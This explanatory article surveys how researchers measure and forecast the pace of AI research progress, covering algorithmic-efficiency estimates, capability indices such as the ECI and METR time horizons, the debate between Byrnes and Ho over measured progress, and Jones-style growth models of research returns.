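# Forecasting the pace of AI research progress

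## What is being forecast when people forecast the pace of AI research?

Forecasting the pace of AI research means predicting how fast researchers will find better ways to build AI systems, and how fast the systems will improve as a result. Forecasters draw trend lines, build economic growth models, survey experts and write detailed scenarios. The subject became more urgent in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that signs had emerged over the previous year of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

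AI companies need such forecasts to decide how many chips to order and how much computing power to spend on experiments. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have also committed to matching their safety precautions to measured capabilities, so they need to know when a model is likely to reach a given capability level. Governments face a similar question when deciding what developers must report and where to set regulatory thresholds.

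"Pace" can refer to how many ideas researchers test, how much computing power their improvements save, or what the finished models can do. The easiest way to see how these measures differ is to follow an idea from proposal to product.

### From an idea to a released model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set the parameters through pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Pretraining loss is the model's average error, after pretraining, on text it has not seen; lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Training compute is the total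 amount of calculation used in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the laboratory that developed it.

The optimizer is the program that adjusts the parameters, and for years the usual choice was AdamW. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed an alternative, Muon. AdamW adjusts each parameter largely on its own, while Muon takes a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate it. Nobody could know in advance how much this would help, but researchers can find out with little compute by training small models with each optimizer. In one such comparison, *Muon* (2025), the new optimizer reached a given loss with 48 to 52% of the compute AdamW needed.

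A good result on a small model does not establish that an idea will work on a large one. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that teams remove most bugs at small scale before they attempt larger runs, but it is uncertain how far many small experiments can substitute for a big one. Some algorithms work only at large scale. Researchers therefore test the idea again on bigger models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, compared the optimizers AdamW and Muon on models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. To reach the same loss, each size needed about 2 billion more tokens of text with AdamW than with Muon, so Muon's advantage had not faded as the models grew. Scaling Muon further, to a model of 16 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, required two changes to the method,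 according to *MuonAll* (2025).

Another idea, hyper-connections, widens the channel that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried it on a model of 27 billion parameters, training became unstable. DeepSeek's researchers then required the matrices that mix signals in the channel to have rows and columns that each add up to one, which keeps a signal from growing out of control as it passes through many layers. *mHC* (2025) reports that, with this change, the model finished with a loss 0.021 below the baseline and beat it on all eight benchmarks tested.

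*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses both the repaired hyper-connections and Muon. It also uses new designs for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Outsiders notice this run, but it usually takes less compute than the rest of the research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found that final training runs took only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Experimental compute is the computing power used to try out ideas. There is never enough of it to try every idea, so someone has to choose, and people in the field call skill at choosing "research taste".

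### Ideas, efficiency and capability

The number of ideas tested is the easiest measure of pace to picture, and more chips or better coding tools can raise it quickly. But a laboratory could run twice as many experiments as last year and make no more progress if the extra experiments are less promising or their gains disappear at larger scales.

Successful ideas increase algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If half the compute suffices, efficiency has doubled, which is roughly what Muon achieved in the small-scale test. Algorithmic progress is growth in this efficiency, from better methods or better data.

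Even for a single idea, the size of the gain depends on how it is measured. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had a lower final test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both optimizers got the same amount of data. But AdamW did better on language models when both got the same training time, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half of that time on its own calculations. Faster code might reverse that result without any change to the idea.

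Capability, meaning what a finished model can do, depends on efficiency and on training compute together. It can therefore rise with no new ideas at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, examined three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the training methods and data stay the same and the compute varies. Their estimates imply that ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on a scale they had built, while the best models in the world were improving by about 0.55 units a year. At that exchange rate, a company with enough money could buy some eight months of ordinary frontier progress by enlarging an old recipe. (The figure is rough: depending on the family, it runs from about 0.28 to 0.46 units.)

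Efficiency can also improve while capability stays the same, as when a developer uses better methods to make an equally good model for less money. Efficiency gains can also help a laboratory that is short of chips stay competitive. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, whose new algorithms partly make up for having less compute than its rivals.

The claim that AI tools have doubled the pace of research can mean different things. Saying that researchers run twice as many experiments is a much weaker claim than saying that algorithmic progress is twice as fast, and neither guarantees that models improve twice as fast.

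### Growth factors, doubling times and effective compute

Forecasters usually state growth as a factor per year. Something that grows 3x a year is 9 times as large after two years and 27 times as large after three. Logarithms make such rates easier to compare. The logarithm of a number is the power to which you raise a fixed base to get that number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so growth by a constant factor becomes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

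Logarithms also convert a growth factor g into a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

A quantity that grows 3x a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 3 months, or about every 7.6 months. One that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Total growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 3.4x |
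| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 16x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 27x |
| 4x | 6 months | 64x |
| 12x | 3.3 months | 1,728x |

These are realistic rates for the industry. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its measurements, shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4x a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which combines the two sources of capability in one number. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute this year. Next year it has 400 units, and its methods are three times as efficient. The new run is then equivalent to using 1,200 units with the old methods. Effective compute has grown 12x, because compute grew 4x and efficiency grew 3x.

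The contributions add on a logarithmic scale, so we can calculate each one's share of the growth. The natural log of 4 (compute) is 1.386 and that of 3 (efficiency) is 1.099, so compute supplies about 56% of the growth and efficiency 44%. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time of effective compute would lengthen from 3.3 months to 7.6. That is a doubtful assumption, because researchers need compute to find efficiency gains.

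The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute on a small model as on a huge one. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lack the data to test it in detail. If an optimizer cuts the compute for a small run by half but for a giant run by only a tenth, there is no single efficiency gain to multiply by.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, to measure what the model can do. A benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores in either range don't show which of two models is better.

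The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them by Epoch AI's current count. If an old model and a middling model both took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model links the two. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, related as follows:

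expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%, and the slope (α) determines how quickly the score climbs from there. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the recorded scores, without using models' release dates or how much compute went into them.

The formula does not fix a zero or a unit, so somebody has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, zero was the difficulty of a benchmark named WinoGrande, and OpenAI's GPT-5 stood at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart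 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it does not make it 16% more capable than GPT-5, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between two particular models. The gain in test score that corresponds to one point varies by benchmark. Near the middle of the curve, it is about 2 percentage points on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and about 5 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the S-curve having the right shape for every benchmark. A differently shaped curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while leaving the order of the models almost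 unchanged.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to find a more intuitive measure. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, for a total of 2,529 hours. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

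probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the point where the curve crosses 50%. The formula is nearly the same as the one behind the ECI, but it uses measured human completion time as the difficulty of a task, while the ECI infers difficulty from the models' scores.

When the horizon doubles, models can succeed half the time on tasks twice as long. Task length is measured by how long people take, and models usually finish much faster, so the horizon is not how long a model works unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was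 inconsistent on the rest. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work one can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

A model's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, depends on who does the work, what the tasks are, and how often the model must succeed. When Kwa and colleagues used repairs to METR's own software as a test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model's horizon on those repairs would differ by a similar factor depending on whose time was used. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon four- to sixfold. For tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

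The two scales also make the same history look very different. When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index appears as exponential growth in hours. We can't tell from either chart whether AI is "really" improving steadily or explosively.

Measurement error adds to the difficulty, especially for the longest horizons. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task set, even though it had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were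 also getting harder to measure.

The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or three years of progress at seven months per doubling. If the gap were constant, a forecaster could correct for it by making every date that much later. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the estimated growth rate would also be wrong.

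## How fast has research reduced the compute that a given capability needs?

OpenAI's GPT-2 was one of the best language models in 2019 and is tiny by today's standards. Researchers keep training new models to match it, which makes it a convenient fixed target for measuring algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or an average factor of about 2.5 per year.

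Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got the same rate by comparing training costs in dollars. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 Google chips for a week at $8 an hour each. By January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat could beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight newer chips, for $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in cost, or about 2.5x a year.

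The two figures agree less than they seem to, because the dollar figure includes cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the 600x breaks down roughly into 6x from cheaper computation, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software that keeps the chips busier, and 8x from better training data. Taking out the hardware leaves 100x, or 1.9x a year. The sevenfold disagreement about the total therefore looks modest when expressed as an annual rate, as do the disagreements among most of the estimates below.

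### The standard estimate of 3x a year

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress in this way on image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that the estimated pace for image recognition could vary about tenfold, depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult level of performance to match.

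For language models, the figure that forecasters quote most often comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. For 231 of these, they had all the data the analysis needed: publication date, parameter count, amount of training text, and a score on one of three standard collections of text. The score was perplexity (the exponential of the loss), which measures how badly a model predicts each token.

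A model from 2022 usually has a lower loss than one from 2015, but it is usually much bigger too. To separate the effect of better methods from that of size, the researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. They usually set E to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly.

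They then added time. Algorithmic progress enters the equation as a multiplier on N and D that grows exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

The equation treats a model published in 2020 as if it were larger, and trained on more text, than a 2015 model of the same size. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those results.

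The fitted values of a and b give one doubling time for effective parameters and another for effective data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The estimated doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is growth of 2.7x a year, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x, and people usually round the 2.7x to 3x.

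Ho and colleagues calculated that progress at about this rate from 2014 to 2023 would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 22,000. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period, accounting for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale). The researchers called the 22,000x figure a naive extrapolation, as they had not seen a saving of even 10,000x anywhere in their data.

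Laboratories with better methods may also choose different amounts of compute, which would bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if the laboratories with the best methods in a given year also train the biggest models, the equation will attribute some of their success to size. This overstates the value of extra compute, so a year of research appears equivalent to less of it and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate comes out too high if the best methods go with small budgets. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, conceded in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, and called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". After an update to the data, Ho also gives a wider confidence interval for the original estimate, from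 1.5x to 64x a year.

The multiplier depends only on the year, so the equation also assumes that gains are the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that this was probably false. They also tried equations whose exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well. They could not tell from their data whether research had saved the same fraction of compute at every scale or had made large models improve faster than small ones.

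### Why an idea can be worth more on a bigger model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small, modern transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and replaced its improved components one at a time with older versions, which is called ablation. The components included the optimizer, the method for tracking word order, and the normalization steps that keep internal signals at a steady size. The biggest gains came from normalization and the optimizer, and each was below 2x.

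The gains also overlapped. When the researchers included the move from LSTMs, the leading earlier design, to transformers, multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, raised the 7.9x to about 76x. The standard estimate is 22,000x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

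Researchers found most of the reduction in compute by varying the size of the models. They trained transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and a few tens of millions of parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continued, the gap would have been about 77 times at the training budgets of 2017.

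The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because the transformer gains more from extra compute. If, for example, cutting the removable part of the loss by a fixed percentage takes 10 times the compute with a transformer and 30 times with an LSTM, each cut triples the transformer's advantage. A 3x advantage becomes 9x and then 27x, even if nobody improves the transformer. An innovation is scale-dependent if the fraction of compute it saves changes with the size of the training run.

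Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size the change from LSTMs to early transformers was worth 352x. A further 3.7x came from a correction known as Chinchilla, after a DeepMind model of 2022. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, a mistake that cost little on small runs and more on big ones. All the other innovations together were worth 2.6x. The product is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (The standard 22,000x, spread over the same eleven years, would be 2.5x a year.)

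Part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is growth in compute, which made an old idea more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with numbers from the first version of the experiments. Efficiency rose 21,400x with compute growing as it did historically, but would have risen 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that 155x would still have come from the switch to transformers.

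The measured rate also depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient every year. If their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant 2x, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the same series doesn't become more efficient over time relative to ordinary transformers.

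Scale dependence seems fairly well established, since the gap between the two designs widened within the range the researchers tested. The totals seem less reliable: the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 21,400x, their abstract for a 2026 conference gave 6,930x, and the latest version gives 3,360x. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 requires extending a line over five orders of magnitude, and a small change in its slope would alter the result enormously. Better training settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap.

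However, the experiments may understate scale dependence. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain increased with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but either would mean that the assumed constant gain of 2x is too low.

### What research achieves at a fixed size

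The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to measuring progress at a constant model size. Contestants use eight chips to train a model of about 124 million parameters, roughly the smallest version of GPT-2, to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as they can. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

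In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach found that nearly all of the contestants' saving came from doing fewer operations, while faster execution on the chips contributed only about 1.1x. Gundlach estimates that algorithmic progress at fixed size and fixed data is 1.6x a year.

This number depends heavily on the starting date. Gundlach treats the first entry as a stand-in for the methods of 2019 and spreads the gain over seven years. Over the 22 months of the contest, a 31-fold gain is about 6.5x a year. The longer period makes sense if contestants were largely adopting ideas that others had published since GPT-2, and the shorter one if they were finding new ideas. They did some of both. Muon, the optimizer from the previous section, was an early success of the contest.

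The speedrun's 1.6x a year is close to the 1.58x that the earlier experiments implied for models of about 10^18 FLOP, but Gundlach finds the match suspicious. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the speedrun rate implies a gain of 6.8x, while the experiments imply 2.85x. One explanation for the gap is that contestants found tricks that work only for this model and this contest. Gains were slightly larger on small models than on bigger ones, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, says some of the innovations are unlikely to scale.

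The contest also excludes better training data. Gundlach estimates from other people's reproductions of GPT-2 that better data, and better use of it, would raise the total from about 30x to 300x, or 2.2x a year. This estimate is much less certain, partly because OpenAI never reported how many passes through the training text it used to train GPT-2.

### Byrnes's criticism and the reply from Epoch

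Byrnes argues that the standard figure is mostly an artifact of the method used to calculate it. If nobody had improved any algorithm between 2018 and 2025, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, the standard method would, by Byrnes's account, still show an extra 10x of algorithmic progress, or about 1.4x a year.

Byrnes guesses that, since 2018, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10x in compute in total, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer, the choice of good settings for training it, better data, methods for handling long texts, and software optimizations. Byrnes does not think software optimizations can sustain exponential growth, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

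Optimizations also create a risk of counting the same gain twice. If a company buys more chips, the difficulty of connecting them might reduce their utilization from 60% to 40%. When engineers bring it back to 60%, the company could call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips has counted those chips twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was perhaps 4x a year. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, suspects that something like this double counting inflated Amodei's figure.

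One reader of Byrnes's essay partly defended Epoch's method. The reader noted that the 2024 dataset contains many models of different sizes from after 2018, so if newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, a good statistical fit should find little progress. This is reasonable for transformers alone. But compute and time rose together, so the data contain few comparisons between older and newer models trained with similar compute, and the preferred equation used the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. The fit could therefore attribute some of the transformer's growing advantage to the time term, as Byrnes claims.

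Ho accepts most of the criticism, which holds that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from scaling up a few innovations, and very little from a steady supply of new algorithms. But Ho still argues that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies an improvement of 2x to 5x a year. Ho also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which algorithms whose gains depend on scale cannot easily explain.

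The two positions are closer than they appear, because Byrnes's 30% a year covers only the learning algorithm, while Ho counts anything that reduces the compute needed to train a given capability. They could both be right if most of the reduction comes from better data. Byrnes and Ho would still expect different results if a laboratory hired more algorithm researchers and changed nothing else.

### Estimates for the whole of training

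This section has so far mostly covered pretraining. Since 2024, many of the largest improvements have come from reinforcement learning, especially from training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gave a one-time gain of about 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

Ho's best guess is that the efficiency of training as a whole grows about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2x and 50x. Several weak estimates inform this guess. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though their designs are recognizably similar. Better data and scale dependence might explain such a large gain, but Ho is not convinced that they fully account for it.

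Researchers can also use benchmark scores to estimate the rate more directly, by picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it over time, and measuring how fast the compute fell. In their paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues got results from 2x to 400x a year with this method, around a central value of 10x. They used it only to check their main estimate of 6x. Comparing individual models can produce absurd estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be an improvement of 244 million times a year.

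### Catching up with an earlier frontier

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher extended this approach to models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them.

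On the median line, the compute needed fell 16x a year. An average weighted towards the scores that Scher trusted most gave 57x, which Scher rounded to 60x in the title. After also considering other research, Scher estimated an overall rate of about 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. Once somebody has built a capable model, others know the goal is achievable and can train a smaller model on the first one's outputs, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the original. The reduction in compute can be large. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it, and used about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year.

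There are good reasons to think that Scher's method overstates the rate. It uses the lowest compute figure at each step, so a model whose compute Epoch has underestimated can set the trend, while one whose compute Epoch has overestimated usually drops out. Newer models may also have had more training on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. The separate trend lines fell at rates from 2x to 30,000x a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Excluding the two models that this critic blamed, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, reduced the weighted average only to 44x and left the median at 16x. The median therefore seems more reliable than the average.

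### Choosing a rate for a forecast

These estimates answer different questions, and a forecaster can go badly wrong by taking the right number for the wrong one.

| Forecasting question | Rate to start from | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How efficient will pretraining be at the frontier if compute keeps growing as before? | 2x to 3x a year | Gundlach and colleagues; Ho and colleagues |
| How fast will efficiency rise across all of training at the frontier? | About 10x a year (2x to 50x) | Ho |
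| How much will better algorithms help if model size and data stay fixed? | About 1.6x a year | Gundlach |
| How soon can others match today's best models with less compute? | 16x to 60x a year | Scher |

Over three years, annual rates of 1.6x, 3x, 10x and 16x compound to about 4x, 27x, 1,000x and about 4,100x, respectively. These differences will carry over into any growth model that takes algorithmic progress as an input.

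The scale dependence of past gains matters little for a forecast in which compute keeps growing, because the forecaster can use the historical rate without knowing how much of it came from new ideas and how much from applying old ones to bigger models. If compute stops growing, the second source of gains ends. The standard 3x rate includes gains that growth in compute helped to produce, so the fixed-size rate is a better starting point in that scenario, though it may be too high or too low. Forethought points out that quite different innovations may become useful at the scale of future training runs, so we can infer little about the algorithms available at 10^27 FLOP from those available at 10^18.

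The distinction matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, a legal limit becomes 27 times less restrictive in three years, and its supporters may feel forced to restrict research as well. At 1.6x a year, it becomes only about four times less restrictive. The catch-up rate is the relevant one when some developers can still train above the limit and others can distil their models. If the limit applied to everyone, there would be no new, larger models to learn from.

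All four rates are based mostly on data from before 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better data or better methods could each lower the loss, so this does not mean that algorithmic progress is seven times faster, but it does make the older rates a less reliable guide to 2027.

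## How do growth models turn research inputs into a predicted pace?

Growth models link research progress to the effort that produces it. Forecasters use them for questions they can't answer from a measured rate such as 3x a year, like what would happen if laboratories hired more slowly or put a million AI agents to work on research. Nearly all of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies.

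### The Jones equation

For AI, the equation relates algorithmic efficiency, A, to research effort, R, which combines researchers, experimental compute and AI labour into one quantity:

new progress per year = θ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant θ only sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = θ × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up at a given moment when research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. Economists often expect a lower value because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double its pace.

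The exponent β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency improves. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage the same team can add in a year. The exponent in the original equation, 1 − β, measures the net effect of past discoveries on new ones. When β is above 1, this exponent is negative, and the same team's gains shrink even in absolute terms as efficiency improves.

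Suppose that efficiency and effort both grow steadily. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives:

log g_A = log θ + λ log R − β log A

In steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side doesn't change and the changes on the right must cancel. Each year log R rises by the growth rate of effort, g_R, and log A rises by g_A. Therefore λ × g_R = β × g_A, and

returns to research = g_A / g_R = λ / β

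The growth rates here are natural logarithms of the annual growth factors. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the returns to research are ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If efficiency grows 9x a year while effort grows 3x, the returns are ln 9 / ln 3 = 2, so efficiency doubles twice for every doubling of effort. Almost every model below uses this ratio because a forecaster can calculate it without knowing λ or β.

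### When effort slows down or jumps

The table covers a hypothetical laboratory whose efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, with λ and β both at 0.5. It shows how the laboratory's pace changes if effort starts doubling every year instead of tripling, and if effort suddenly quadruples and then goes on tripling every year.

| Years after the change | Pace if effort growth slows to 2x a year | Pace after a one-time fourfold jump in effort |
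|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x a year | 9x a year |
| 1 | 2.6x | 4.7x |
| 2 | 2.3x | 3.7x |
| 3 | 2.2x | 3.4x |
| Eventually | 2x | 3x |

When effort growth slows, progress slows only gradually, because the laboratory still has the large research effort it built up earlier. Problems then get harder faster than effort grows, until the pace settles at 2x a year. A higher β would make this adjustment quicker.

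The fourfold jump in effort immediately doubles the growth rate, because 4^0.5 is 2. Efficiency then grows 9x a year instead of 3x, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. But the laboratory uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace gradually returns to 3x a year. Its efficiency ends up four times as high as it would otherwise have been, a permanent lead of about 15 months. To sustain the faster pace, effort would have to grow faster every year.

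In the Jones equation, a one-time boost to researchers' output speeds up progress only temporarily. This is another reason to be careful with the claim that AI has doubled the pace of research.

### Ideas getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results across the US economy and in several industries. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 0.27. Using their own method, which assumed that λ was 1, the economists estimated β at 3.1, which gives returns of about 0.32. At that β, a country whose productivity has doubled needs 8.6 times as much research effort to keep growing at the same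 rate. They also found steeply diminishing returns in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same US data with an equation that allows for random variation. Their estimate of the returns was similar, about 0.25, but they could not rule out that λ was zero, so the data offered only weak evidence that research effort had affected productivity at all. This may be because of how effort was measured. Bloom and his co-authors had divided spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated men, and not all such spending goes into research that raises productivity.

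Even with better measurement, the exponents λ and β would be hard to estimate separately, because productivity and research effort both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. When two quantities grow steadily together, a λ of 1 with a β of 3 fits about as well as a λ of 2 with a β of 6, because the ratio is the same. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating the two exponents.

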